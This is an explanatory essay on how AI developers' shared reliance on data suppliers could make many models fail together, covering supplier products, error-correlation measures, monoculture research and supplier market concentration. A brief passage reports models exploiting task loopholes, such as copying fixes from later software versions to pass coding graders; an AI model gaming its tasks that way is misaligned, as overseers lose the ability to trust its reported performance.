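# Correlated failures when many AI models depend on the same data suppliers

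## What data suppliers sell, and the argument that shared suppliers create shared failures

AI developers buy some of their training material from outside organisations, known as data suppliers. Publishers and other owners license archives, staffing companies pay experts to write and grade answers, and specialist firms build simulated tasks in which a model can practise. Some suppliers work for several competing developers at once. The concern is that one supplier's error, bias or security breach could affect many models together, and those models could then give the same wrong answers to the same questions. This is called correlated failure, which means that models fail on the same inputs, or at the same time, more often than their separate failure rates predict.

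Suppose a supplier builds a copy of a financial data terminal and sells practice tasks for it, including one that asks for a company's average annual growth over five years. A program marks each attempt against the supplier's answer key. The first and last figures are five years apart, so the right method takes the fifth root of total growth. But whoever wrote the key counted six year-end figures and took the sixth root, which gives 8.3% for a company that grew 10% a year. Four developers buy the tasks, and training rewards all four models for repeating the error. An analyst who doubts one model's answer and asks another of the four gets 8.3% again.

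### Where bought material enters training

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In the first and much larger stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a training corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The summary, which EU law requires, lists public datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with pages from the company's own crawler, some users' chats and text generated by other models. It also has entries for datasets licensed from rightsholders and private datasets from other third parties. At this stage, developers buy data as bulk archives and mix it into a far larger amount of web text. Data that someone has selected, written, labelled or checked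 is called curated data, as opposed to the raw web.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question or finish a job. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They give it demonstrations, which are good answers to imitate. They also collect preference data, which records which of several answers a person judged better, and train the model to give the kind of answer that people chose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. These methods take much less data than pretraining, and outside suppliers produce a good part of it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report it covers finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training. If so, bought data probably influences models more than its share of the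 training text suggests.

### Four products

A licensed archive is a body of existing records that its owner allows a developer to use. Ooak, a Paris start-up, has licensing agreements with about 70 organisations, including law firms and scientific laboratories (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). It pays each between $50,000 and $1 million for access to emails, chats and project files. Its software gives every employee a consistent substitute name, so that a reader can still follow one decision from an email thread to a project ticket, and the company that supplied the records must approve them before release. The records are valuable because they link decisions to outcomes, such as an order for stock to the record that shows whether the goods arrived. Ooak turns them into practice tasks for US AI labs. In an earlier, simpler sale, OpenAI bought mathematics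 content from the British education company where Ooak's chief executive then worked. The problems came with answers, so researchers could check a model's work.

Experts have to write demonstrations and grading rubrics from scratch. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day for work of this general kind, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A demonstration may be a finished answer or a record of every step towards one. A rubric lists criteria for grading answers that a simple test can't check, and another AI model usually applies it. A lawyer might write a contract review as the demonstration, and then a rubric that gives points for finding the termination clause and for noticing that nothing caps the client's liability. Any problem the lawyer doesn't know to look for will be missing from both the review and the rubric.

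Suppliers of preference data sell people's judgement. A worker sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes partnerships with "data work platforms", whose workers select preferred answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). What the model learns depends on who those workers are and what instructions they follow. If they tend to prefer a confident tone, the model will come to sound more confident.

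The newest of the four products is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated task with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. Developers mostly use environments for practice, but also as tests and as a source of successful attempts for a model to imitate. An error in an answer key could therefore teach a model a mistake, and a test built on the same key would mark that mistake as correct.

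### What many developers buy, and what only one does

A shared supplier matters most when it sells the same product to more than one customer. The clearest case is environments, which suppliers sell either exclusively or to several customers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much, so a developer has a strong reason to accept material that its rivals also use. The chief executive of Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, told Shao (2026) in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers, though they may not have bought the same environment. Archives are also easy to resell, because the records exist before any buyer does. Ooak's contracts keep its customers' names confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether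 two labs hold the same emails.

Preference data is usually made to order, since workers tend to compare answers from the buyer's own model. Much expert work is also made to order, because developers commission it to fix particular weaknesses, and what they order is a commercial secret. Scale AI, once one of the largest contractors, worked for all the labs until Meta absorbed most of the company. SemiAnalysis reports that several labs then largely stopped using Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most.

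Two developers can share a supplier even if they receive none of the same files. They still depend on the same pool of contractors, written guidelines and quality control. When a supplier sells the same task to several developers, a mistake in the answer key gives them all the same error. A bad guideline, or a group of contractors who secretly use a chatbot to do their work, would cause errors that differ from one customer's data to another's and are harder to trace to one source.

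### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A few data suppliers reach most deployed models.
2. Models that share training data tend to share errors.
3. A supplier's fault can pass a developer's checks and survive training.
4. Models that fail together do more harm than models that fail separately.

Concentration among data suppliers is therefore a systemic risk, a danger to everyone who relies on AI models and not just one careless developer's customers.

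The conclusion depends on all four premises, and each could be false, or true only to a degree that makes the risk small.

Supplier reach is the share of deployed models whose training used a given supplier's material. It would be low if developers made most of their data themselves, paid for exclusivity, or spread their orders over many small firms. All of this happens to some extent. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", and Shao reports that the number of data brokers has grown enough to prompt talk of a bubble. But Halluminate's customer list suggests that a supplier can have wide reach without being large. Outsiders can learn little about supplier reach from public documents. Anthropic confirms that it uses both licensed and other private datasets but does not name the suppliers. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the AI Accountability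 Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset the company describes.

There is some experimental support for the premise that shared data produces shared errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that classifiers trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than expected by chance. Their results were mixed when the shared component was a large pretrained model, and depended considerably on how it was adapted to a task. The premise would be false for data suppliers if each developer's other data and methods outweighed the shared data. It could also be true but matter little, because nearly all developers train on much the same public web. If that alone makes their models err alike, replacing a shared supplier with five separate ones would change very little.

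The invented growth-rate case looks weakest on the premise about checks. A model that calculates correctly would fail that task every time, and developers tend to discard tasks with a pass rate of zero, partly because a model learns nothing from attempts that all get the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The bad key would get past this check only if the models already made the sixth-root mistake occasionally, and training would then reward those attempts. A grader that is too generous is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the model passes and nothing looks wrong. One researcher described coding tasks in which a model could look up later versions of the software, which already contained the fix, and copy it. Every model that practised on such a task could learn the same shortcut.

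Developers do look for such faults. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes across thousands of environments, with AI models reading some 400 transcripts in full and a person examining the notable claims. The reviewers looked for misbehaviour by the model, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, so they were more likely to find a careless grader than a subtle bias in what experts count as a good answer. If reviews like this one catch most faults, or if later training erases what they miss, a supplier's mistakes will rarely cause failures in the models trained on its data.

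The last premise, which concerns harm, is often taken for granted but holds only in some cases. Ten models that each get one answer in a hundred wrong will produce the same number of wrong answers on average whether or not their mistakes coincide. Coincidence makes things worse only where someone was relying on a second model to be right, or where the damage grows faster than the number of failures. It also has an advantage, since a fault common to every model may be easier to notice and needs only one correction at the source. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss when firms in a hiring market act on common advice, and concludes that this does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. The conclusion applies only to markets that fit the model.

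### Where the idea comes from

The argument that shared suppliers create shared failures is older than the trade in training data. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made it about operating systems, at a time when Microsoft Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The paper argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because an attacker could easily predict what the next computer would be running. It also distinguished two defences that people tend to confuse, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy, or keeping spare copies, protects against random faults but does almost nothing against an attack that exploits a flaw in every copy. The only protection against that kind of attack is diversity, as when a farmer plants more than one crop so that a single blight cannot destroy everything.

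Their publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust case, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. The technical argument outlasted the dispute. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that three years later Microsoft itself announced "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista. The parallel with data suppliers is imperfect in two ways. A worm spreads from machine to machine, whereas a bad dataset harms only the models that train on it. Copies of Windows also had identical flaws, while two models that share a supplier are at most similar.

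Gary Gensler, then at MIT and soon to chair the US Securities and Exchange Commission, applied the idea to finance and to data. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) described five pathways by which wide use of deep learning could make the financial system fragile, including reliance on common data sources. "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Vereckey in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*. Their examples included Google's hold on traffic data. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) adds Gensler's point that Intercontinental Exchange had come to dominate the mortgage data business by buying other firms, and that such a company can become a "single point of failure". Gensler repeated the warning as SEC chair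 in a speech reported by CFO Dive, in which he predicted that even the biggest financial firms would come to rely on "some aggregated data pool or some foundation model somewhere".

Financial authorities have since taken up much of this. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, lists the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of their models among the features of AI that can amplify systemic risk. The argument about data suppliers extends this concern from AI providers to the firms that sell them data.

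The term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from computer science. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined it as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and showed that it can lower the quality of their decisions even when no shock occurs. In the paper's model, a single vendor sends every customer the same ranking of job candidates, so what the customers share is closer to a finished product than to an ingredient. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover systems that are only similar, because their makers built them from common parts. The first such part they tested was training data.

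## What counts as correlated failure, and when it is worse than separate failures

Two models will sometimes be wrong about the same question by coincidence. If each gets 5% of questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of questions. Their failures are correlated if they are wrong together more often than that. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of reliability engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, calls this positive dependence, meaning that the failure of one item makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

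Whether failures look correlated depends on which questions are counted. Suppose two models get 1% of everyday questions and half of tax law questions wrong, and that their mistakes are independent within each subject. On a test where one question in ten is about tax law, each model will be wrong about 6% of the time and both will be wrong 2.5% of the time. That is about seven times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent across the whole test, and the excess arises only because both models are bad at tax law. Others can therefore check a claim that models fail together only if it specifies the inputs and what counts as a failure.

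### Concentration, monoculture, homogenization and contagion

Market concentration describes who sells to whom. A supplier with most of the market might deliver sound data, or make different data for each customer, and its customers' models would then not be especially likely to fail together. Algorithmic monoculture means that developers built their systems from the same algorithm or the same parts, and those systems can still be very accurate.

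Outcome homogenization occurs when the same applicants or patients get bad results from every system they encounter more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues treat monoculture as one possible cause among others. Hiring managers who share a prejudice, for example, will turn away the same people even if they use no software.

In contagion, one failure causes another, as when a bank defaults and its creditors then cannot pay their own debts. Engineers call this cascading failure and distinguish it from common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Rausand and Lundteigen report that the field still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades, but the most comprehensive one they cite excludes failures that are consequences of other failures. The argument about data suppliers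 concerns common causes. If four developers buy the same bad answer key, the key causes all four failures. Contagion would begin if one of them published its model's answers and a fifth developer trained on those.

Engineers also distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In the answer key example, the root cause is the author's miscounting of the years, and the coupling factor is the sale of one task to four developers. Removing either would prevent the joint failure, but only improving answer keys would also help a developer who is the only buyer of a bad one.

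### Four borderline cases

Some questions are so hard that every model gets them wrong. These count as correlated failures, but a supplier may not have caused them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) set such cases aside in their mathematical analysis, *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They note that if a single model is almost certain to fail on an input, no procedure can make it unlikely that all models fail there unless it adds information. Blaming a supplier would require evidence that similar models trained without its data do better.

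A wrong answer key can produce a correlation that isn't real. If a test marks the correct answer to a question as an error, every model that answers it correctly will seem to fail, and a researcher who trusts the marks will wrongly conclude that the models' errors are correlated. But if developers train their models on the same wrong key, as with the growth-rate task, the correlation is real.

A supplier may also go bankrupt or stop serving its customers. Models already in use will answer as before, because a finished model no longer needs its training data. The developers' next models may come out later or be worse, but this would be a correlated failure only if several of them lacked the same knowledge, such as knowledge of a new tax rule.

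Finally, thieves may copy a supplier's confidential files. A single breach could expose several developers' trade secrets and contractors' private information on the same day. But if the thieves don't alter the data, no model's answers change. Losing a supplier or a secret can be very expensive, and more so in a concentrated market, but neither is a reason to expect several models to give the same wrong answer.

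### Three measures

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the rate at which two models fail together. If the first is wrong with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, then

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. The rest is extra overlap, which depends on the error correlation ρ. This is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions. If both error rates are 5%, both models fail on 0.25% of questions at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.3, the extra overlap is 0.3 × 4.75%, or 1.425%, for a total of 1.675%.

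A low correlation helps only if the models are also accurate. Suppose a user replaces one of these two models with a less similar one that halves ρ to 0.15 but is wrong 15% of the time. The joint failure rate then rises to about 1.9%. Gorbett and colleagues warn of this tradeoff, and they also note that two models can never fail together more often than the more accurate one fails alone.

The formula counts a joint failure even when the two models give different wrong answers, though a user who compares those answers will at least notice a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

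With more than two models, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all of them fail at once. Bommasani and colleagues measure this directly by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the systems' failure rates. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would reject 1 good applicant in 1,000. If all three actually reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

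Dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected if systems failed independently separates homogenization from accuracy, since inaccurate systems will all fail many of the same people by chance. But a high ratio can describe very few people, so it is informative only alongside the joint failure rate. If two systems are each wrong 1% of the time and make identical mistakes, the ratio is 100, and both systems fail the same one person in 100. If they are each wrong half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2, but at that ratio both fail the same half of everyone.

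Reliability engineers start from causes. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen call perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries, divides each component's failures into those peculiar to it and those from a shared cause that disables every component at once. The fraction from shared causes is β. If each of k models fails with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is roughly

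βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

If five models each fail with probability p = 1%, and a fraction β = 10% of each model's failures come from causes that make all five fail, then all five fail together about once in 1,000 times (10% of 1%). The chance that five separate failures coincide is negligible. If all failures were independent, the probability of all five failing together would be 1% to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, so the shared causes make total failure about ten million times as likely.

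The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate for language models. Engineers usually get β from expert judgement, records of past failures or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, though Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. For software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, look instead for the attributes that link redundant programs. The simple model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail, so it would exaggerate the effect of a supplier that serves three of five developers.

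### An experiment with 27 programs

Even people who share no supplier tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers discovered this when they tried to make software more reliable with N-version programming. In this method, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

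*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any reference books, because separate companies might easily use the same ones.

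A program had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. Each program got different cases, because shared cases might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been run on several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be about 126, which can be calculated from the test statistic in the paper. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. A mistake in only the gold version, which served as the answer key, would have made all 27 programs appear to fail together. That never happened, so such a mistake cannot explain the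 result.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the average suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 cases in total, so chance predicts less than one shared failure. Using it to check the Virginia program would have caught none of the 323 failures. Yet the error correlation ρ for this pair is only about 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on hundreds of other cases. A moderate ρ is therefore possible even when one program is useless as a check on the other.

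About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes on them. Alternatively, programmers may make many different mistakes, and ordinary testing may catch the unusual ones and miss the common ones. If the same is true of training data, a developer's checks could leave the data with fewer errors but a higher proportion of shared ones.

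The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that voting might still be worthwhile, just less so than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method still attacked them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. More recently, The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with writing many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably have more in common than the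 programs the 27 students wrote for the experiment.

Models with no data supplier in common will still fail together more often than they would by chance, if only because they face the same hard questions. A shared supplier is therefore responsible only for joint failures above the rate for models that don't share one.

### When joint failure costs more

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which shared training data makes failures coincide without raising their average number. A group of reliable borrowers makes up one in 1,000 of the population, and a dataset of 1,000 people picked at random has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. Suppose a model trained on such a dataset rejects the group because it has no evidence that these people repay their loans. If five lenders use five separate datasets, an average of 1.8 lenders will reject the group, and there is a 0.7% chance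 that all five will. If all five buy the same dataset, the average is still 1.8, but the chance that all five reject the group rises to 37%.

Clustering does more damage where losses are convex, meaning that each additional failure at the same time adds more harm than the last. Suppose ten hospitals in a region use AI models to direct incoming patients, and each model breaks down on one day in 100. Ambulances can go to another hospital if one is affected, but not if all ten are. If the damage grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, one breakdown causes 1 unit of damage and ten at once cause 100. The average damage is then 0.109 units a day if the breakdowns are independent, and 1 unit a day if all ten hospitals always break down together, about nine times as much from the same number of breakdowns. Many other losses grow only in proportion to the number of failures. If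 ten people ask a chatbot for the date of a battle and get it wrong, the harm is ten times that of one wrong answer, whether the errors have one cause or ten.

Correlation also weakens second opinions. Gorbett and colleagues calculate what share of the better model's mistakes a second model will expose by disagreeing with it. The share is 1 minus the ratio of the joint failure rate to the lower of the two error rates. For true-or-false claims and two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, it is 95% when the errors are independent. At ρ = 0.3 it falls to 66.5%, so the second model misses about one mistake in three instead of one in twenty. Both models are as accurate as before, but the user has less protection and can't see the difference, because agreement looks the same whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

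Someone turned down for a job or a loan can apply elsewhere, but Cohen and colleagues observe that a person who seems to have several chances may have closer to one. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call the result "systemic exclusion", a term that *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) groups with outcome homogenization and with Ifeoma Ajunwa's "algorithmic blackballing". In Creel and Hellman's view, an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not usually wrong that person, who can try the next employer. But if the same arbitrary reason operates across a whole sector, the applicant loses a large part of her opportunities, and nobody can justify that loss. They think this is wrong even if the people shut out have nothing else in common. They also argue that having many companies does not protect applicants if the companies all train on the same or similar data,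 which is the concern with shared data suppliers.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. But Hedden and Raghavan do not accept the general argument that sharing an algorithm makes applicants more likely to end up without a job. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even when employers share an algorithm, an applicant whom the first employer passes over may well be the next employer's first choice, because the people ranked above her have already found jobs. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending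 up without a job, whether or not the employers use the same ranking.

This is a good objection where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm instead accepts everyone above a set score, separate algorithms let more people in. They consider this unrealistic for jobs. It is much more realistic for loans, where a bank can lend to any applicant who looks safe enough, and for most of what people ask language models. Giving one patient a wrong answer about a drug dose does not give another patient a right one. Systemic exclusion therefore seems a stronger argument against shared data in lending and advice than in hiring, the example its proponents mostly use.

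### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm can lead firms to make worse hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human reviewer or a vendor's ranking. The ranking is more accurate than either reviewer, but both firms receive the same one, while the reviewers make independent mistakes. They proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though the two hires together would be worth more if both firms used their reviewers.

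The theorem holds under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about which candidate is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival chose with the less accurate method.

An invented example meets both conditions. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A reviewer ranks them correctly 80% of the time, and the algorithm does so 88% of the time. When either is wrong, it reverses the order. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

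| | Rival uses its reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its reviewer | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 5.40 instead of the 5.48 it would have had if both had kept their reviewers. They do worse because two independent reviewers overlook the best candidate only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, a single mistake by it leaves the best candidate unhired, which happens 12% of the time.

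The loss in this example is only 1.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than 89.6% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are of similar size. In one, sharing the algorithm reduces the value of the firms' hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct markets where the harm is much greater, and others where there is none. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Firms might never notice a loss, because no sudden failure would draw their attention to it.

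*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms and lets applicants choose among their offers. This makes the case against sharing stronger for employers. If every firm judges independently, an applicant needs only one high score to get an offer. When extreme errors are rare enough, the best of many scores is an excellent guide to ability, so with enough firms, almost everyone hired is among the ablest applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor. If the firms share a score, one error can keep a strong applicant out of every firm or let a weak one in.

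Applicants as a group do better with the shared score. The same number of them find jobs, but anyone who scores above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take the one she likes best. With separate scores, people more often have to settle for a lower choice. They also gain more from sending out many applications, which favours those with the means to do so. But some strong applicants who would almost certainly find a job under separate scores risk finding none under a shared one, so a cautious person in that position might reasonably prefer separate scores. Peng and Garg add that their results do not address the danger that a shared algorithm spreads a racial or class bias through the whole market.

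### The case for sharing one very good source

Sharing a component may be better when that component is good enough. Two models that make exactly the same mistakes, but only on 1% of questions, fail together 1% of the time, while the pair with 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 fail together 1.675% of the time. A data supplier might therefore lower the rate of joint failure even as it raised the correlation, if its experts were much more careful than anyone a developer could hire directly.

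Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the hiring theorem, show that combining many different algorithms into one and giving it to every firm can work at least as well as using the algorithms separately, and often better. They doubt whether this is practical. A data supplier could do something similar by having several experts answer each question independently before it settles on an answer. This would reduce the ordinary mistakes of individual experts, but it would not protect customers from an intruder who altered the answers afterwards. Hedden and Raghavan also think discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm produces every outcome.

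How much more reliable the shared source has to be depends on how losses add up. If damage grows as the square of the number of hospitals affected, the ten hospitals would break even on a common system only if it failed on about 0.11% of days, a ninth as often as each of their separate systems. If the damage from each failure were just added together, any improvement in reliability would be enough.

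## How concentrated the supply of curated data is

Several data suppliers each work for more than one of the leading AI developers, so the first premise is fairly secure as a claim about companies. Outsiders know much less about whether those developers receive the same data. The press most often reports revenue and valuation, which are little help in answering that question.

### The main suppliers in late 2026

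The fullest public account of a supplier's customers concerns Mercor. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site that had seen the company's financial documents, reported that Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, some $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

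Gross revenue counts everything customers pay. Mercor passes about two-thirds of it on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents. Mercor has grown since then. Its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), and the research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October.

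Surge AI and Scale AI were both far larger than Mercor in 2024. Forbes put Surge's revenue that year at about $1.2 billion, and Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data trade, repeats that figure. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the American data trade, puts Surge's revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale's at $870 million. It also describes immense demand for Surge's work from OpenAI and the labs trying to catch up with it.

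The other well-known suppliers are harder to measure. Turing grew out of a technical recruiting business and now sells training services and synthetic (model-generated) data, according to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Handshake built its data business on a job network for students and graduates, Buteau

 notes, and Huxiu reports that it employs about 800 experts full time. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. But valuations reflect expected future sales. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese firm that reached that valuation with only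 $30 million in orders.

These figures show that there are few buyers, but they can't be used to calculate market shares because they mix half-year revenue, annualized revenue and investors' expectations. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each leading lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation by September 2025. A supplier that wants to grow has to sell to the same few companies as its rivals, so large suppliers nearly always have customers in common.

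### How customers left Scale AI

Until mid-2025, Scale AI was the clearest case of one supplier with many competing customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among the companies for which Scale prepared training data. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. According to Buteau, rival labs worried that their strategies and technical methods would leak. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI also pulled back.

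Scale AI's customers could evidently leave easily. Experts can write answers for one staffing company as easily as for another, whereas a chip supplier can keep dissatisfied buyers because nobody else makes an equivalent chip. If buyers can leave this fast, a supplier whose data turned out to be bad might not stay widely used for long.

However, OpenAI and Google both left Scale and are now both on Mercor's customer list. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later. The timing suggests that Scale's troubles contributed to that growth, though they cannot explain all of it. When several developers leave one shared supplier for another, they still have a supplier in common. Switching also affects only future purchases. A finished model keeps whatever it learned from the old supplier's data, and the developer can keep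 training new models on files it has already bought.

The labs left Scale to protect secrets. Meta likewise suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Neither case shows how quickly a developer would react to a mild bias in the data, which it would first have to notice. The best evidence that buyers switch suppliers over quality comes from China. According to Huxiu, large developers there run ablation tests on one supplier after another, training a model with and without the supplier's data and comparing the results. They permanently blacklist suppliers whose data brings no improvement. The test is good at detecting useless data, but it would miss a fault that leaves scores unchanged or raises them.

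### Sales to Chinese laboratories

American suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported that US data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year from China's six largest AI labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes this estimate to two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labeling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments.

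The estimate of $500 million a year for expert-written data from US firms alone looks too high. Huxiu puts China's budget for the most advanced kinds of training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), though the two figures may well cover different things. Even if the $500 million estimate is right, it comes to about $83 million per lab, a twelfth of what Hovde reports for a leading lab.

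In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied. ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine sold environments, but it reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an inference, as neither lab has described its purchases in such detail.

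A data purchase too small to register much in a supplier's accounts can still change what a model can do. In an example from a Mercor guide cited by EconoTimes, Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, which anyone can download and adapt. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%.

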